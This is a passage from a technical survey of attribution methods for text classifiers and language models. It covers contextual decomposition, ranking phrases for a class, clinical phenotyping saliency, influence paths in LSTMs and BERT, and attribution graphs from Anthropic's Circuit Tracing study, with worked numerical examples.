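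L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1.5, the shares are 0.60 and −1.06, which add up to tanh(−0.5) = −0.46. If one term is a bias, it always comes first, because Murdoch and colleagues found that this improved the results.

Each gate is now a sum, so multiplying two of them gives a product for every pair of terms. Suppose an LSTM has read "not" and is now reading "good", and the shares at this step are as follows (the numbers are invented).

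| | From the bias | From "not" | From "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate, i | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New information, g | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The network adds 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 to the cell state. Products that involve only "good", or "good" and a bias, sum to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. The corresponding products for "not" sum to −0.6. The two products that mix the words, 0.2 × (−1) and 0.1 × 0.6, sum to −0.14.

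When the phrase is "good", the mixed products go into γ and the word's score stays at 0.42. When the phrase is "not good", they go into β and the phrase's score is the full −0.32. A product of two biases always goes into γ.

The same principle applies to the forget gate. If a later word such as "but" erases part of a phrase's contribution to the cell state, the loss goes into γ and does not count against the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate because doing so did not improve the results.

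The two parts always add up exactly, but the split depends on these conventions. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) describes the result as only an approximation of a word's effect and uses the error to measure how strongly words depend on each other.

### Tests of contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order. They used business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which also has sentiment labels for phrases. They then selected film reviews in which a phrase making up one-third to two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation in the right direction) to 1 (complete separation).

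| Method | Word correlation, films | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Replacing a word with zeros | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Contextual decomposition had little advantage for single words, and on Yelp it did worse than cell decomposition. Its advantage was much clearer for phrases. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases.

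Murdoch and colleagues also tested negation on its own, using phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They subtracted the scores of the negation word and the words it negates from the whole phrase's score, which left the interaction between them. The interaction scores from contextual decomposition clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative, but the two groups overlapped around 0 when the scores came from replacing words with zeros.

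Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to the comparison with logistic regression. An LSTM can use word order and context, so a correct explanation of it need not match logistic regression, which cannot. They make the same point about phrase labels, which ignore the rest of the sentence. The objection is sound, because a method that gives "favorite" a negative score in "used to be my favorite" fails these tests even if the word did lower the LSTM's score there. The tests show that contextual decomposition recovers the usual sentiment of a phrase, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

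Arras and colleagues also point out that each word or phrase needs its own pass through the network, so the time needed to score every word grows with the square of the text's length.

### Building a hierarchy of phrases

A text of 20 words contains 210 phrases, too many to show. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) selects among them by building phrases up from single words. The algorithm scores each word, takes the highest-scoring ones, and tries adding a neighbouring word to each. It ranks the longer phrases by how much the extra word changed the score, keeps the highest-ranked, and repeats this until it has included the whole text. For "not very good", the hierarchy would show "very" strengthening "good" and then "not" reversing "very good".

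Scoring phrases in a hierarchy can show where a prediction went wrong. An LSTM misclassified one review as positive. The phrase "a great ensemble cast" scored positive, and a longer phrase saying that the cast couldn't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" scored negative. Both scores were reasonable. The error appeared only when the hierarchy joined the two phrases, so the network had probably learned a wrong interaction between them.

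Singh and colleagues also extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network. At first they used rules similar to the original ones, but these performed badly on deep image classifiers. They then replaced the averaging rule for ReLU units with a simpler one, in which the phrase's part of the output is ReLU(β). The two rules give different results on the two-word network.

| Rule for ReLU units | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
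|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over orders | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(β) | −5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging gives "good" a score of 4, halfway between its contribution alone, 2, and its contribution beside "not", 6. This divides the interaction between the words, so it no longer appears separately. In an LSTM, interactions can still appear in the products of gates, but this network has none. The ReLU(β) rule keeps the interaction separate. In a ReLU network with no biases or pooling, the rule gives a phrase the same score as running the network on that phrase alone.

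*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) later adapted contextual decomposition to transformers, to find which internal components carry out a task.

### Removing the influence of context

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows that in both versions of contextual decomposition, changing the words around a phrase can change its score β, so β doesn't come from the phrase alone. In the original version, the averaging formula contains γ, which depends on the other words. That is why "good" scores 4 beside "not" in the table above but would score 2 alone. The version by Singh and colleagues divides each bias between β and γ according to their sizes, so the other words affect the phrase's share.

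Dependence on context matters because an interaction is the score of a combined phrase minus the scores of its parts. If the parts' scores already include some of the interaction, the result is wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore want phrase scores that are not simply sums of word scores and do not depend on context.

Their solution is to average over many contexts:

phrase score = average over sampled contexts of [class score with the phrase − class score with the phrase masked]

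Long phrases rarely occur twice in a training set, so a language model generates the contexts by replacing up to N words around the phrase and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Sampling and occlusion applies the formula directly by replacing the phrase with padding symbols, and it works with any classifier. Sampling and contextual decomposition instead compares the output of every non-linear function inside the network with and without β, and averages the differences at each function.

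In the two-word network, if the language model puts "not" before "good" in one sample out of ten and leaves the position empty in the others, "good" scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. If it puts "not" there in half the samples, the score is 4. The score now depends on the language model instead of the word that was actually there, so two language models can give different explanations of the same classifier.

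Jin and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using 20 samples and N = 10. They correlated word scores with the coefficients of a linear model and phrase scores with human sentiment ratings.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
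| Running the classifier on the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Original contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version by Singh and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Sampling helped a great deal with BERT, but for phrases in the LSTM it was hardly better than the much simpler method of running the classifier on the phrase alone. People also ranked the explanations by how much each one made them trust the classifier, and on the BERT film reviews they preferred sampling and occlusion to the version by Singh and colleagues. All these measures are based on agreement with people or with a linear model, so the objection to the earlier tests applies here too.

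Context independence also has a drawback. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it makes their scores a kind of global explanation, because the scores describe what a phrase usually does to the classifier's output. A reader who wants to know how the classifier reached one particular decision may need the score of "good" beside "not". The hierarchy partly makes up for this, since the score for "not good" includes the interaction between the two words.

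Hierarchies that join only neighbouring words can also miss interactions between words that are far apart, as *PE* (2024) points out. It builds phrase trees from words that need not be adjacent. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small number of important interactions among as many as 1,000 parts of an input, where earlier methods could handle about 20. On long texts, its scores reconstructed a language model's outputs up to 20% better than scores for single parts. The search needs around 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts that number by a factor of ten by using the fact that when several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually interact as well.

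## Ranking phrases for a whole class

Researchers rank phrases for a whole class by combining each phrase's scores from many texts. Different ways of combining the same scores can produce lists with almost no phrases in common, so a reader needs to know the combining rule as well as the attribution formula.

### Choosing the candidates

Murdoch and Szlam could not score every phrase in the Yelp data they used for one of their LSTMs. The 560,000 training reviews average 160 words, and a review of that length contains 790 phrases of one to five words, which makes about 440 million phrases in total. They considered only runs of consecutive words in which each word multiplies the exponential of a class score by more than 1.1, which means adding more than about 0.095 to the score. A neutral word in the middle of a phrase therefore splits it in two.

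In a convolutional classifier, the candidates are the phrases that survive max-pooling, and the filters' widths fix their lengths.

Phrase length also affects the ranking. If a phrase's score is the sum of its word scores, every extra word with a positive score raises the total, so long phrases tend to rank higher. But long phrases recur less often, which leaves fewer occurrences to combine. Murdoch and Szlam obtained longer phrases from Yelp than from their much smaller set of film reviews.

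### Combining the occurrences

Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives four phrases these scores for the negative class. The phrases and numbers are invented.

| Phrase | Score at each occurrence | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waste of time" | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| "the ending" | 5.0, 0.2, −0.4, −0.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| "Tuesday matinee" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
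| "of the" | 0.1 in each of 100 reviews | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

"The ending" ranks above "waste of time" by maximum but below it by mean. "The ending" has the highest maximum because of a single review, "Tuesday matinee" has the highest mean because it occurs only once, and "of the" has the highest sum because it is so common. "Waste of time" is the only phrase that repeatedly counts as strong evidence, but it doesn't rank first under any of these three rules. It would rank first by mean if the list required at least two occurrences.

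Ranking phrases by their maximum score helps find those that can affect the classifier's output, even if they rarely do. The maximum doesn't show a phrase's typical effect, and it favors frequent phrases because they have more chances of an extreme score.

The same problems appear in real classifiers. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) combines scores from a method that marks a word as an "anchor" if randomly changing the rest of the text almost never changes the prediction. For toy reviews that a classifier judged not to be spam, ranking words by the number of times they were anchors put "not", "but", "it" and "the" at the top. Ranking them by the proportion of their occurrences that were anchors put "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" at the top.

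Mor and colleagues proposed a compromise. With the setting they used, it ranks words by:

2 × (word's share of all anchors) − (word's share of all non-anchors)

A word like "the" loses points because it accounts for a large share of the non-anchors, and a rare word gains little because it accounts for a small share of the anchors. The new list still began with "not" and "but", though it also included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

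They then deleted the listed words from the texts and measured the fall in the class's probability. The proportion rule did worst. The simple count did about as well as the new rule, so this test gives little reason to choose between them. The list included "small", a word few people would have guessed had a large effect. In another test, adding "It is just a small item" to spam reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small".

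The simplest protection against rare phrases is a minimum frequency, which Mor and colleagues set at five occurrences. Such a minimum matters a great deal for hospital notes. In *Combining deep learning with token selection for patient phenotyping* (2020), Yang, Dehmer and colleagues counted 48,848 distinct words and numbers in 1,610 discharge summaries, 20,293 of which occurred only once. *TopEx* (2023) addresses the opposite problem, that sums favor common words, with an option to divide each word's summed absolute scores by its frequency. The result is a mean, which favors rare words again.

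In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) combined phrases' ranks instead of their scores. They scored phrases with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added. For each text, they kept the k highest-scoring phrases and gave them points, from 1 for the first down to 1/k for the last. A phrase's final score is its total points divided by m + k, where m is the number of texts in which it made the top k. With k = 5, a phrase that came first in one text scores 1/6, or 0.17, and one that came first in 50 texts scores 50/55, or 0.91.

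Using ranks prevents one text with unusually large scores from dominating the list. But m leaves out texts in which a phrase occurred without reaching the top k, so a phrase that ranked first in 20 texts and missed the top k in 2,000 others gets the same m as one that occurred in only 20 texts and ranked first in all of them.

Some networks don't require combining scores across occurrences. Pryzant, Sone and Basu (2018), in *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style*, used two networks to look for wording that made people click on search advertisements, whatever the brand. One network was convolutional, and they averaged its phrase scores over occurrences. The other had a hidden layer with no non-linear function, and they added up the products of weights along its paths, as in the connection weights formula. The sum is exact for such a network,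 so the ranking comes directly from the weights, but the network cannot learn interactions between phrases.

Pryzant and colleagues judged their lists by how well the phrases predicted clicks beyond what the brand explained, and by how strongly the phrases were associated with the right outcome. On a measure combining the two, the phrases for successful clothing advertisements scored 1.68 with the path method and 0.43 with an ordinary regression. This is good evidence that the phrases are informative about advertising, but weaker evidence about the network, because a phrase can predict clicks even if the network didn't use it.

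### Contrast and duplicates

A phrase that adds 2 to every class score does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A list for one class should therefore compare each phrase's score for that class with its scores for the others. One way is to lower the score of any word that is important to several classes. Mor and colleagues tried this and found it made little difference, since most anchors already belonged to a single class.

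Duplicates are a problem because several filters often pick out the same words. In one television review, Zhao and colleagues found "extremely pleased", "am extremely pleased" and "extremely pleased with" among the highest-scoring phrases, some of them more than once. They first added the scores of identical phrases, then merged overlapping ones into "am extremely pleased with", which scored 3.749. Adding the scores preserves their total, whereas keeping only the largest would lose part of it.

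Merging can also produce fragments such as "good the picture ease of", and a merged phrase is less likely to occur in another text. Zhao and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their class lists. "No problems" ranked third for positive reviews, while "same problem" and "the problem" were in the top ten for negative ones, a difference that a list of single words would not show.

### Turning phrases into a classifier

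Murdoch and Szlam's score for a phrase already contains a contrast between classes. For each occurrence, they multiply together the factors of its words, which are the exponentials of the LSTM word scores. Then they average over occurrences:

phrase score for class 1 = average product for class 1 / average product for class 2

The score for class 2 is the same fraction upside down, and the phrase goes to the class with the higher score.

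Averaging exponentials gives extra weight to the largest values, so this rule lies between a mean and a maximum. Suppose one phrase adds 0 and 3 to the score for class 1 in its two occurrences, another adds 2 both times, and neither affects class 2. The second phrase has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but the first ranks higher because its average factor is 10.5, against 7.4 for the second.

The highest-ranked phrases looked sensible, such as "worst customer service ever" for negative Yelp reviews and "well worth your time" for positive film reviews. To check them, Murdoch and Szlam built a classifier that goes down the ranked list, stops at the first phrase it finds in the text, and returns that phrase's class.

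| Classifier | Yelp accuracy | Film review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules from cell-decomposition scores | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Rules from cell-difference scores | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradient scores | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Matching a single phrase can classify 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly. Cell decomposition was the best source of phrases for these long reviews, but not for the shorter film reviews. The gradient scores were unsigned, which makes it harder to assign a phrase to a class.

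These figures measure how often the rules match the correct labels, but a test of an explanation should measure how often they match the LSTM. The error rates in the table still give a range for that agreement. On Yelp, the LSTM was wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the best rules on 13.5%. With only two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they disagreed on between 8.8% and 18.2% of reviews and agreed on between 81.8% and 91.2%. For film reviews, the same calculation gives a much wider range of agreement, from 63.5% to 88.9%.

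Even perfect agreement between the rules and the LSTM would not show that the LSTM works by finding one decisive phrase, and some of the rules' errors show that it does more. The rules classified one review as positive because it contained "witty dialogue", but the rest of the sentence criticized the film for treating the dialogue with "a baffling casual approach". The LSTM classified that review correctly.

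### Phrases for ten medical conditions

Gehrmann and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the phrases. They used 1,610 discharge summaries from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. At least two annotators labeled each summary for ten conditions, including advanced heart disease, alcohol abuse, obesity and depression. The labeling took over 500 hours. The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each condition, with filters that covered up to five words.

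They compared the networks with classifiers based on cTAKES, a program that recognises medical concepts in text. In one version, clinicians first removed the concepts irrelevant to the condition. The networks did better on most conditions. For obesity, the network's F1 score was 97 out of 100, against 71 for the best cTAKES classifier. The F1 score combines the proportion of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the proportion of actual cases it finds. For alcohol abuse, the network was slightly behind, at 81 against 83.

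To find the network's most important phrases, they defined a phrase's saliency as the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the filter's response to the phrase. They computed the loss for a positive label, whatever the correct label was. They then collected the phrases with the highest saliency from all the summaries and removed duplicates. For the cTAKES classifier, they ranked the concepts the clinicians had chosen by a standard measure of how much the classifier used each one.

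Clinicians then rated the top five phrases and the top five concepts for each condition, from 0 for unrelated to 3 for a direct indicator. They saw the name of the condition but no surrounding text, and did not know where the items came from. The 300 ratings averaged 2.44 for the network's phrases (standard deviation 0.89) and 1.9 for the concepts (0.97). Gehrmann and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001. Because each item received about three ratings, the ratings were not fully independent, and the result is less certain than the p-value indicates.

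The comparison also changed several things at once. The two lists came from different classifiers and used different measures of importance. One list contained wording from the notes, while the other contained standard terms such as "Heart" and "Magnesium". A clinician might prefer "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis" to "Heart" simply because it is more specific.

The published phrases have some obvious flaws. "EF 20 30" appears twice for heart disease because one version has an opening bracket, so the two were not exact duplicates. The list for alcohol abuse includes "Consciousness Alert".

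### What the phrase saliency measures

The formulas in the article lead to a simple expression for the saliency. The derivation is original to this report and does not appear in the article. The class score is again Σⱼ vⱼpⱼ + c, where pⱼ is the hidden value of filter j and vⱼ its edge weight. With y for the predicted probability of the condition:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−class score))

loss for a positive label = −log y

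The derivative of this loss with respect to the class score is −(1 − y). The derivative of the class score with respect to the filter's largest response is vⱼ, as long as that response is above zero. By the chain rule, the phrase that produced the largest response has:

phrase saliency = (1 − y) × |vⱼ|

The hidden value pⱼ no longer appears, and 1 − y is the same for every phrase in a text, so the ranking within a text depends only on the filters' edge weights and not on how strongly the phrases activated them. The convolutional phrase score, vⱼpⱼ, includes both the edge weight and the activation. An invented network with two filters and a bias of −1 shows the difference.

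| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Edge weight | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden value | 0.1 | 3 |
| Phrase score | 0.2 | 3 |
| Phrase saliency | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The class score is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. Filter B's phrase contributes 15 times as much to the score as filter A's, but has only half the saliency. Filter A would supply the most salient phrase in every text where it is active, however weakly it responded. As with other forms of gradient saliency, a phrase that counts against the condition can rank as high as one that counts for it.

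The factor 1 − y gives phrases higher saliency in texts where the predicted probability of the condition is lower. A phrase from filter A has a saliency of 0.02 in a text with a probability of 0.99 and 1.0 in a text with a probability of 0.5. If a phrase is such strong evidence that it raises the predicted probability almost to 1, its saliency is close to zero. The factor is largest when the probability is close to 0, so a list drawn from all the summaries would favor phrases from patients predicted not to have the condition.

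It is unclear whether this formula produced the published phrases. *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint of the study, used the norm of the convolutional layer for positive predictions instead of a derivative. That norm measures how strongly the filters responded and leaves out the edge weights, so it would favor filter B in the example. The two formulas should usually rank phrases differently, yet the preprint and the article print the same phrases in the same order for both heart disease and alcohol abuse. The ratings may therefore apply to phrases that the earlier formula selected.

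Two changes would turn the saliency into the phrase score. Differentiating the class score instead of the loss removes 1 − y, and multiplying the signed derivative by the hidden value restores the phrase's activation. Rescaling the saliencies within each text before combining them also removes 1 − y, but it still ignores the hidden values. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) rescaled them this way in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* because saliencies from different texts are not directly comparable.

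Ebert and colleagues also grouped texts with similar salient words instead of making a single list for the class. Among 2,500 film reviews that BERT classified as negative, the largest group had words such as "terrible" and "boring" at the top. A group with only 5% of the reviews had "10", "4", "3" and "/" at the top, because these reviews contained ratings such as "4 / 10", which revealed the sentiment. In a single list, more common words could easily have hidden this shortcut.

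### Why the ratings measure plausibility

The clinicians judged whether a phrase was medically related to a condition, but they could not see whether the network had used it. "Alcohol abuse" should get a 3 for that condition even if deleting it would not change any prediction, and a list copied from a medical textbook could have scored higher than the network's phrases. The clinicians had also helped label the summaries, so they knew the definitions the phrases were supposed to match.

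A faithful list can deserve low ratings if the classifier has learned something wrong. Gehrmann and colleagues describe an earlier model of death from pneumonia that treated asthma as a sign of better survival. The hospital had sent all pneumonia patients with a history of asthma to intensive care, however mild their illness, so asthma was associated with less severe cases in its records. A faithful explanation of that model would list asthma as evidence for survival, and a clinician would be right to call it medically misleading. Similarly, if "Consciousness Alert" influenced the alcohol classifier, it belongs on the list whatever rating it receives.

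## Path scores in transformers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word in a text, starting with the word's embedding, and updates every list in each layer. In a layer, attention first brings in information from other words, and then a small network with one hidden layer processes each list separately. A BERT classifier computes the class scores from the final list for a special marker at the start of the text.

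Each transformer layer has several attention heads. For each word, a head multiplies the vectors at all the positions it can attend to by a trained weight matrix, then outputs a weighted average of the results. To compute the attention weights, it derives a query from the current word's vector and a key from each attended vector, then applies softmax to the dot products of the query and keys, which makes the weights add up to 1.

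Skip connections and normalisation also matter for path scores. A skip connection adds a layer's output to its input, so information can also bypass the layer. Normalisation divides each list of numbers by a measure of its overall size to bring it to a standard scale.

Attention heads and skip connections multiply the number of paths. In a BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads, a text of ten words has about 10²⁴ paths from one word's embedding to another position in the last layer, even without counting separate hidden units. In a ReLU network, the edge weights are fixed and the text only determines which paths are active. In a transformer, the text also changes the strength of each path, because it determines the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization.

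An invented example shows why this complicates attribution. A head at "good" attends to "not" and "good", whose embeddings are again 1 and 2, and all its trained weights are 1. The query is 2 and the keys are 1 and 2, so their products are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. The softmax of these products gives attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and the head outputs 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 2 = 1.88.

If the attention weights are held fixed, the path from "not" contributes 0.12 to the output. But without "not", all the attention would go to "good" and the output would be 2. Including "not" lowers the output by 0.12 because it draws attention away from "good", which has a larger value. The derivative includes this effect and is −0.09. A word's score can therefore change sign depending on whether a method holds attention fixed or differentiates through it, and the methods below differ in this choice.

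Most path-scoring methods for transformers explain language models, which predict a missing or next word, so they use the score of each possible word in place of a class score. The formulas also apply to classifiers, but the experimental findings may not.

### Derivative paths through an LSTM

The approach began with *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, which examines how a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, chooses between a singular and a plural verb when predicting the next word. After "the boys behind the tree", for example, it should score "run" above "runs". The output to explain, q, is the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong one. The input is x − x′, the part of the subject's embedding x that encodes number, where x′ is the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys".

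The nodes on a path are the LSTM's gates and states. If a path passes through nodes n₁ to nₖ, its score is:

path score = (x − x′) × average of (∂n₁/∂x × ∂n₂/∂n₁ × … × ∂q/∂nₖ)

The average runs along the straight line from x′ to x, as in integrated gradients, so the scores of all the paths add up to the change in q. Unlike the cell-decomposition score, this sum includes a word's influence on the gates.

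There were 16 paths when the verb directly followed the subject, 6,946 when a prepositional phrase came between them, and 41,561 when both a prepositional phrase and an adverb did. The same path had the largest positive score in every type of sentence. It enters the second layer's cell state at the subject and stays there until the verb. Its share of the positive attribution ranged from 47% in the simplest singular sentences to 3% in the longest plural ones.

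To test the path, the researchers replaced the gate values and new information outside it with their averages. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the full model chose the right verb 87% of the time. It was right 70% of the time with only the subject's main path intact, and 51% of the time, close to guessing, with everything except that path intact. Removing the main path from the other noun ("tree") raised accuracy to 93%, since that noun often leads the model to choose the wrong verb form. The subject's main path matters, but the drop from 87% to 70% shows that the other paths do too.

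### Influence patterns

BERT has too many paths to list, so Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, group them into patterns. A pattern is a sequence of nodes and includes every path that passes through them in that order, whatever route it takes between them. A pattern's influence is the product of the derivatives along each path, summed over all its paths and averaged along a line from a baseline to the input.

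The chain rule makes this sum easy to compute. Suppose two paths lead from node a to node b, with products 2 and 3, and two lead from b to c, with products 1 and 4. The four complete paths have products 2, 8, 3 and 12, which add up to 25. The derivative of b with respect to a is 2 + 3 = 5, the derivative of c with respect to b is 1 + 4 = 5, and 5 × 5 is also 25. For a pattern with nodes π₁ to πₖ:

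pattern influence = average of (∂π₂/∂π₁ × ∂π₃/∂π₂ × … × ∂πₖ/∂πₖ₋₁)

A greedy search then looks for an influential pattern for each word. It starts with a pattern containing only the word and the output, which covers every path between them. It adds the first-layer position that leaves the pattern with the most influence, then does the same for each later layer. A second round chooses one attention head or the skip connection between each pair of neighbouring positions in the pattern, which narrows it to a single path. If the word's overall influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative pattern instead.

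The search can miss the best path. Suppose node A carries an influence of 5, split evenly over five continuations, while node B carries 4 along a single one. The search picks A and ends with a path worth 1, although the path through B is worth 4. For each of 100 words, Lu and colleagues compared the pattern found by the search with 1,000 random patterns, and the search's pattern almost always scored higher. This shows that the patterns are far better than average, but the network has at least 10¹¹ paths, so the comparison can't establish that they are the best.

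Lu and colleagues tested the method on grammar tasks and sentiment classification. Each grammar task had 1,000 sentences, in which a six-layer BERT filled in a masked verb or pronoun. For sentiment, they used a 12-layer BERT and 220 sentences of at most 17 words from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Across all the tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the detailed patterns, and attention heads made up the rest. Lu and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot describe how information flows through BERT. The 75.4% figure probably overstates the role of skip connections, because the search compares the skip connection with each head separately. If the skip connection carried 28% of the influence in a layer and each of 12 heads carried 6%, the search would choose the skip connection even though the heads together carried 72%.

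They also zeroed all nodes outside the patterns of the words with positive influence and measured the accuracy of what was left.

| Nodes kept | Verb agreement across an object clause | Pronoun gender | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 96% | 73% | 92% |
| Positions chosen by the search | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| Positions with the highest conductance | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Positions chosen by attention weights | 61% | 65% | 47% |
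| Heads and skip connections chosen by the search | 70% | 89% | 86% |
| The same, with all heads in place of each skip connection | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The last row is better evidence of the skip connections' importance than the 75.4% figure, because all of a layer's heads together could not replace those connections. Choosing positions by conductance worked nearly as well as the search, so most of the benefit comes from using derivatives rather than attention weights.

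The rise in pronoun accuracy from 73% to 99% is a reason for caution about the test. In the grammar tasks, positive influence means influence towards the correct answer, so the procedure removes many of the causes of the model's mistakes, whereas a faithful reduction would keep the mistakes. On sentiment, too, the reduced model must have disagreed with the original on at least 5% of the sentences.

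For sentiment, patterns of positions held only about 7% of the positive influence, and the single paths through attention heads and skip connections held about 1%. In the grammar tasks, patterns of positions held roughly 22% to 33% and single paths 14% to 21%. Lu and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more diverse than grammatical number and that the larger model spreads it over more routes. A diagram of one path per word can therefore leave out nearly all the positive influence in a sentiment classifier.

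Two of Lu and colleagues' sentiment examples resemble the two-word network, although BERT classified both correctly. In "not good", the patterns of the two words did not meet inside the network, and "not" supported the negative class much more strongly than "good" did. In "not bad", "not" counted against the correct positive class, while the path from "bad" met "not" in an inner layer and strongly supported that class. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and as a negation only before a negative adjective. Two sentences are too few to establish that, but the suggestion is easy to test on more sentences.

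### Attribution graphs

A path can have an exact score and still be hard to interpret, because hidden units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the hidden units with a much larger set of units called features. It trains the features to reproduce the outputs of the transformer's small networks, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each feature reads the list at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

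They applied this to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, both of which predict the next word. The research model's largest set had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each position, and Haiku's had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

For one text, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their actual values. The effect of feature s on the total in feature t is then:

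edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the hidden value of s, and wₛₜ is the sum over all routes from s to t that run through attention heads and skip connections without passing through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total, so this part of the graph decomposes that total completely. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model continued with "DAG", edges ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to features for the whole acronym.

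Multiplying these edges along a path would give the activation-weighted path score, with its superfluous hidden values and its dependence on the scale of each unit. Ameisen and colleagues avoid both problems by normalising the edges before they multiply them:

normalised edge from s to t = |aₛwₛₜ| / Σᵣ |aᵣwᵣₜ|

If all the edges into a ReLU unit without a bias are positive, the denominator equals the unit's hidden value and cancels that value in the unit's outgoing edges, as in relevance propagation. Rescaling the unit does not change the normalised edges, even when some of the original edges are negative.

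A node's influence on the output is the sum, over all paths, of the products of normalised edges. Put the normalised edges in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then holds the sums over all paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on:

influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The series is finite because no path returns to an earlier layer, and the matrix inverse gives its sum without listing the paths.

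In the two-word network, unit 1 receives 1/3 of its input from "not" and unit 2 receives 3/5. The units supply 3/5 and 2/5 of the input to the class score. The influence of "not" is therefore 1/3 × 3/5 + 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.44, and the influence of "good" is 0.56. This calculation is Garson's formula with each edge weight multiplied by the value that passes along the edge. Like Garson's shares, influence cannot show that "not" lowers the score. However, the edges in the displayed graph keep their signs, and Ameisen and colleagues use influence mainly to decide which nodes to display. Their default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and keeps roughly 80% of the influence.

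### What the replacement leaves out

The features reproduce the original network only approximately, with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's small networks with features, its most likely next word matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the result.

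To explain a particular text, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". The output then matches the original exactly, but the error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. The share of influence that reaches the words themselves measures how much the graph explains, and was 61% in one example graph. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each important node whose direct inputs are mostly not errors, was 80%. They call this the completeness score, but it is unrelated to the completeness of an attribution. For a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why Haiku refused.

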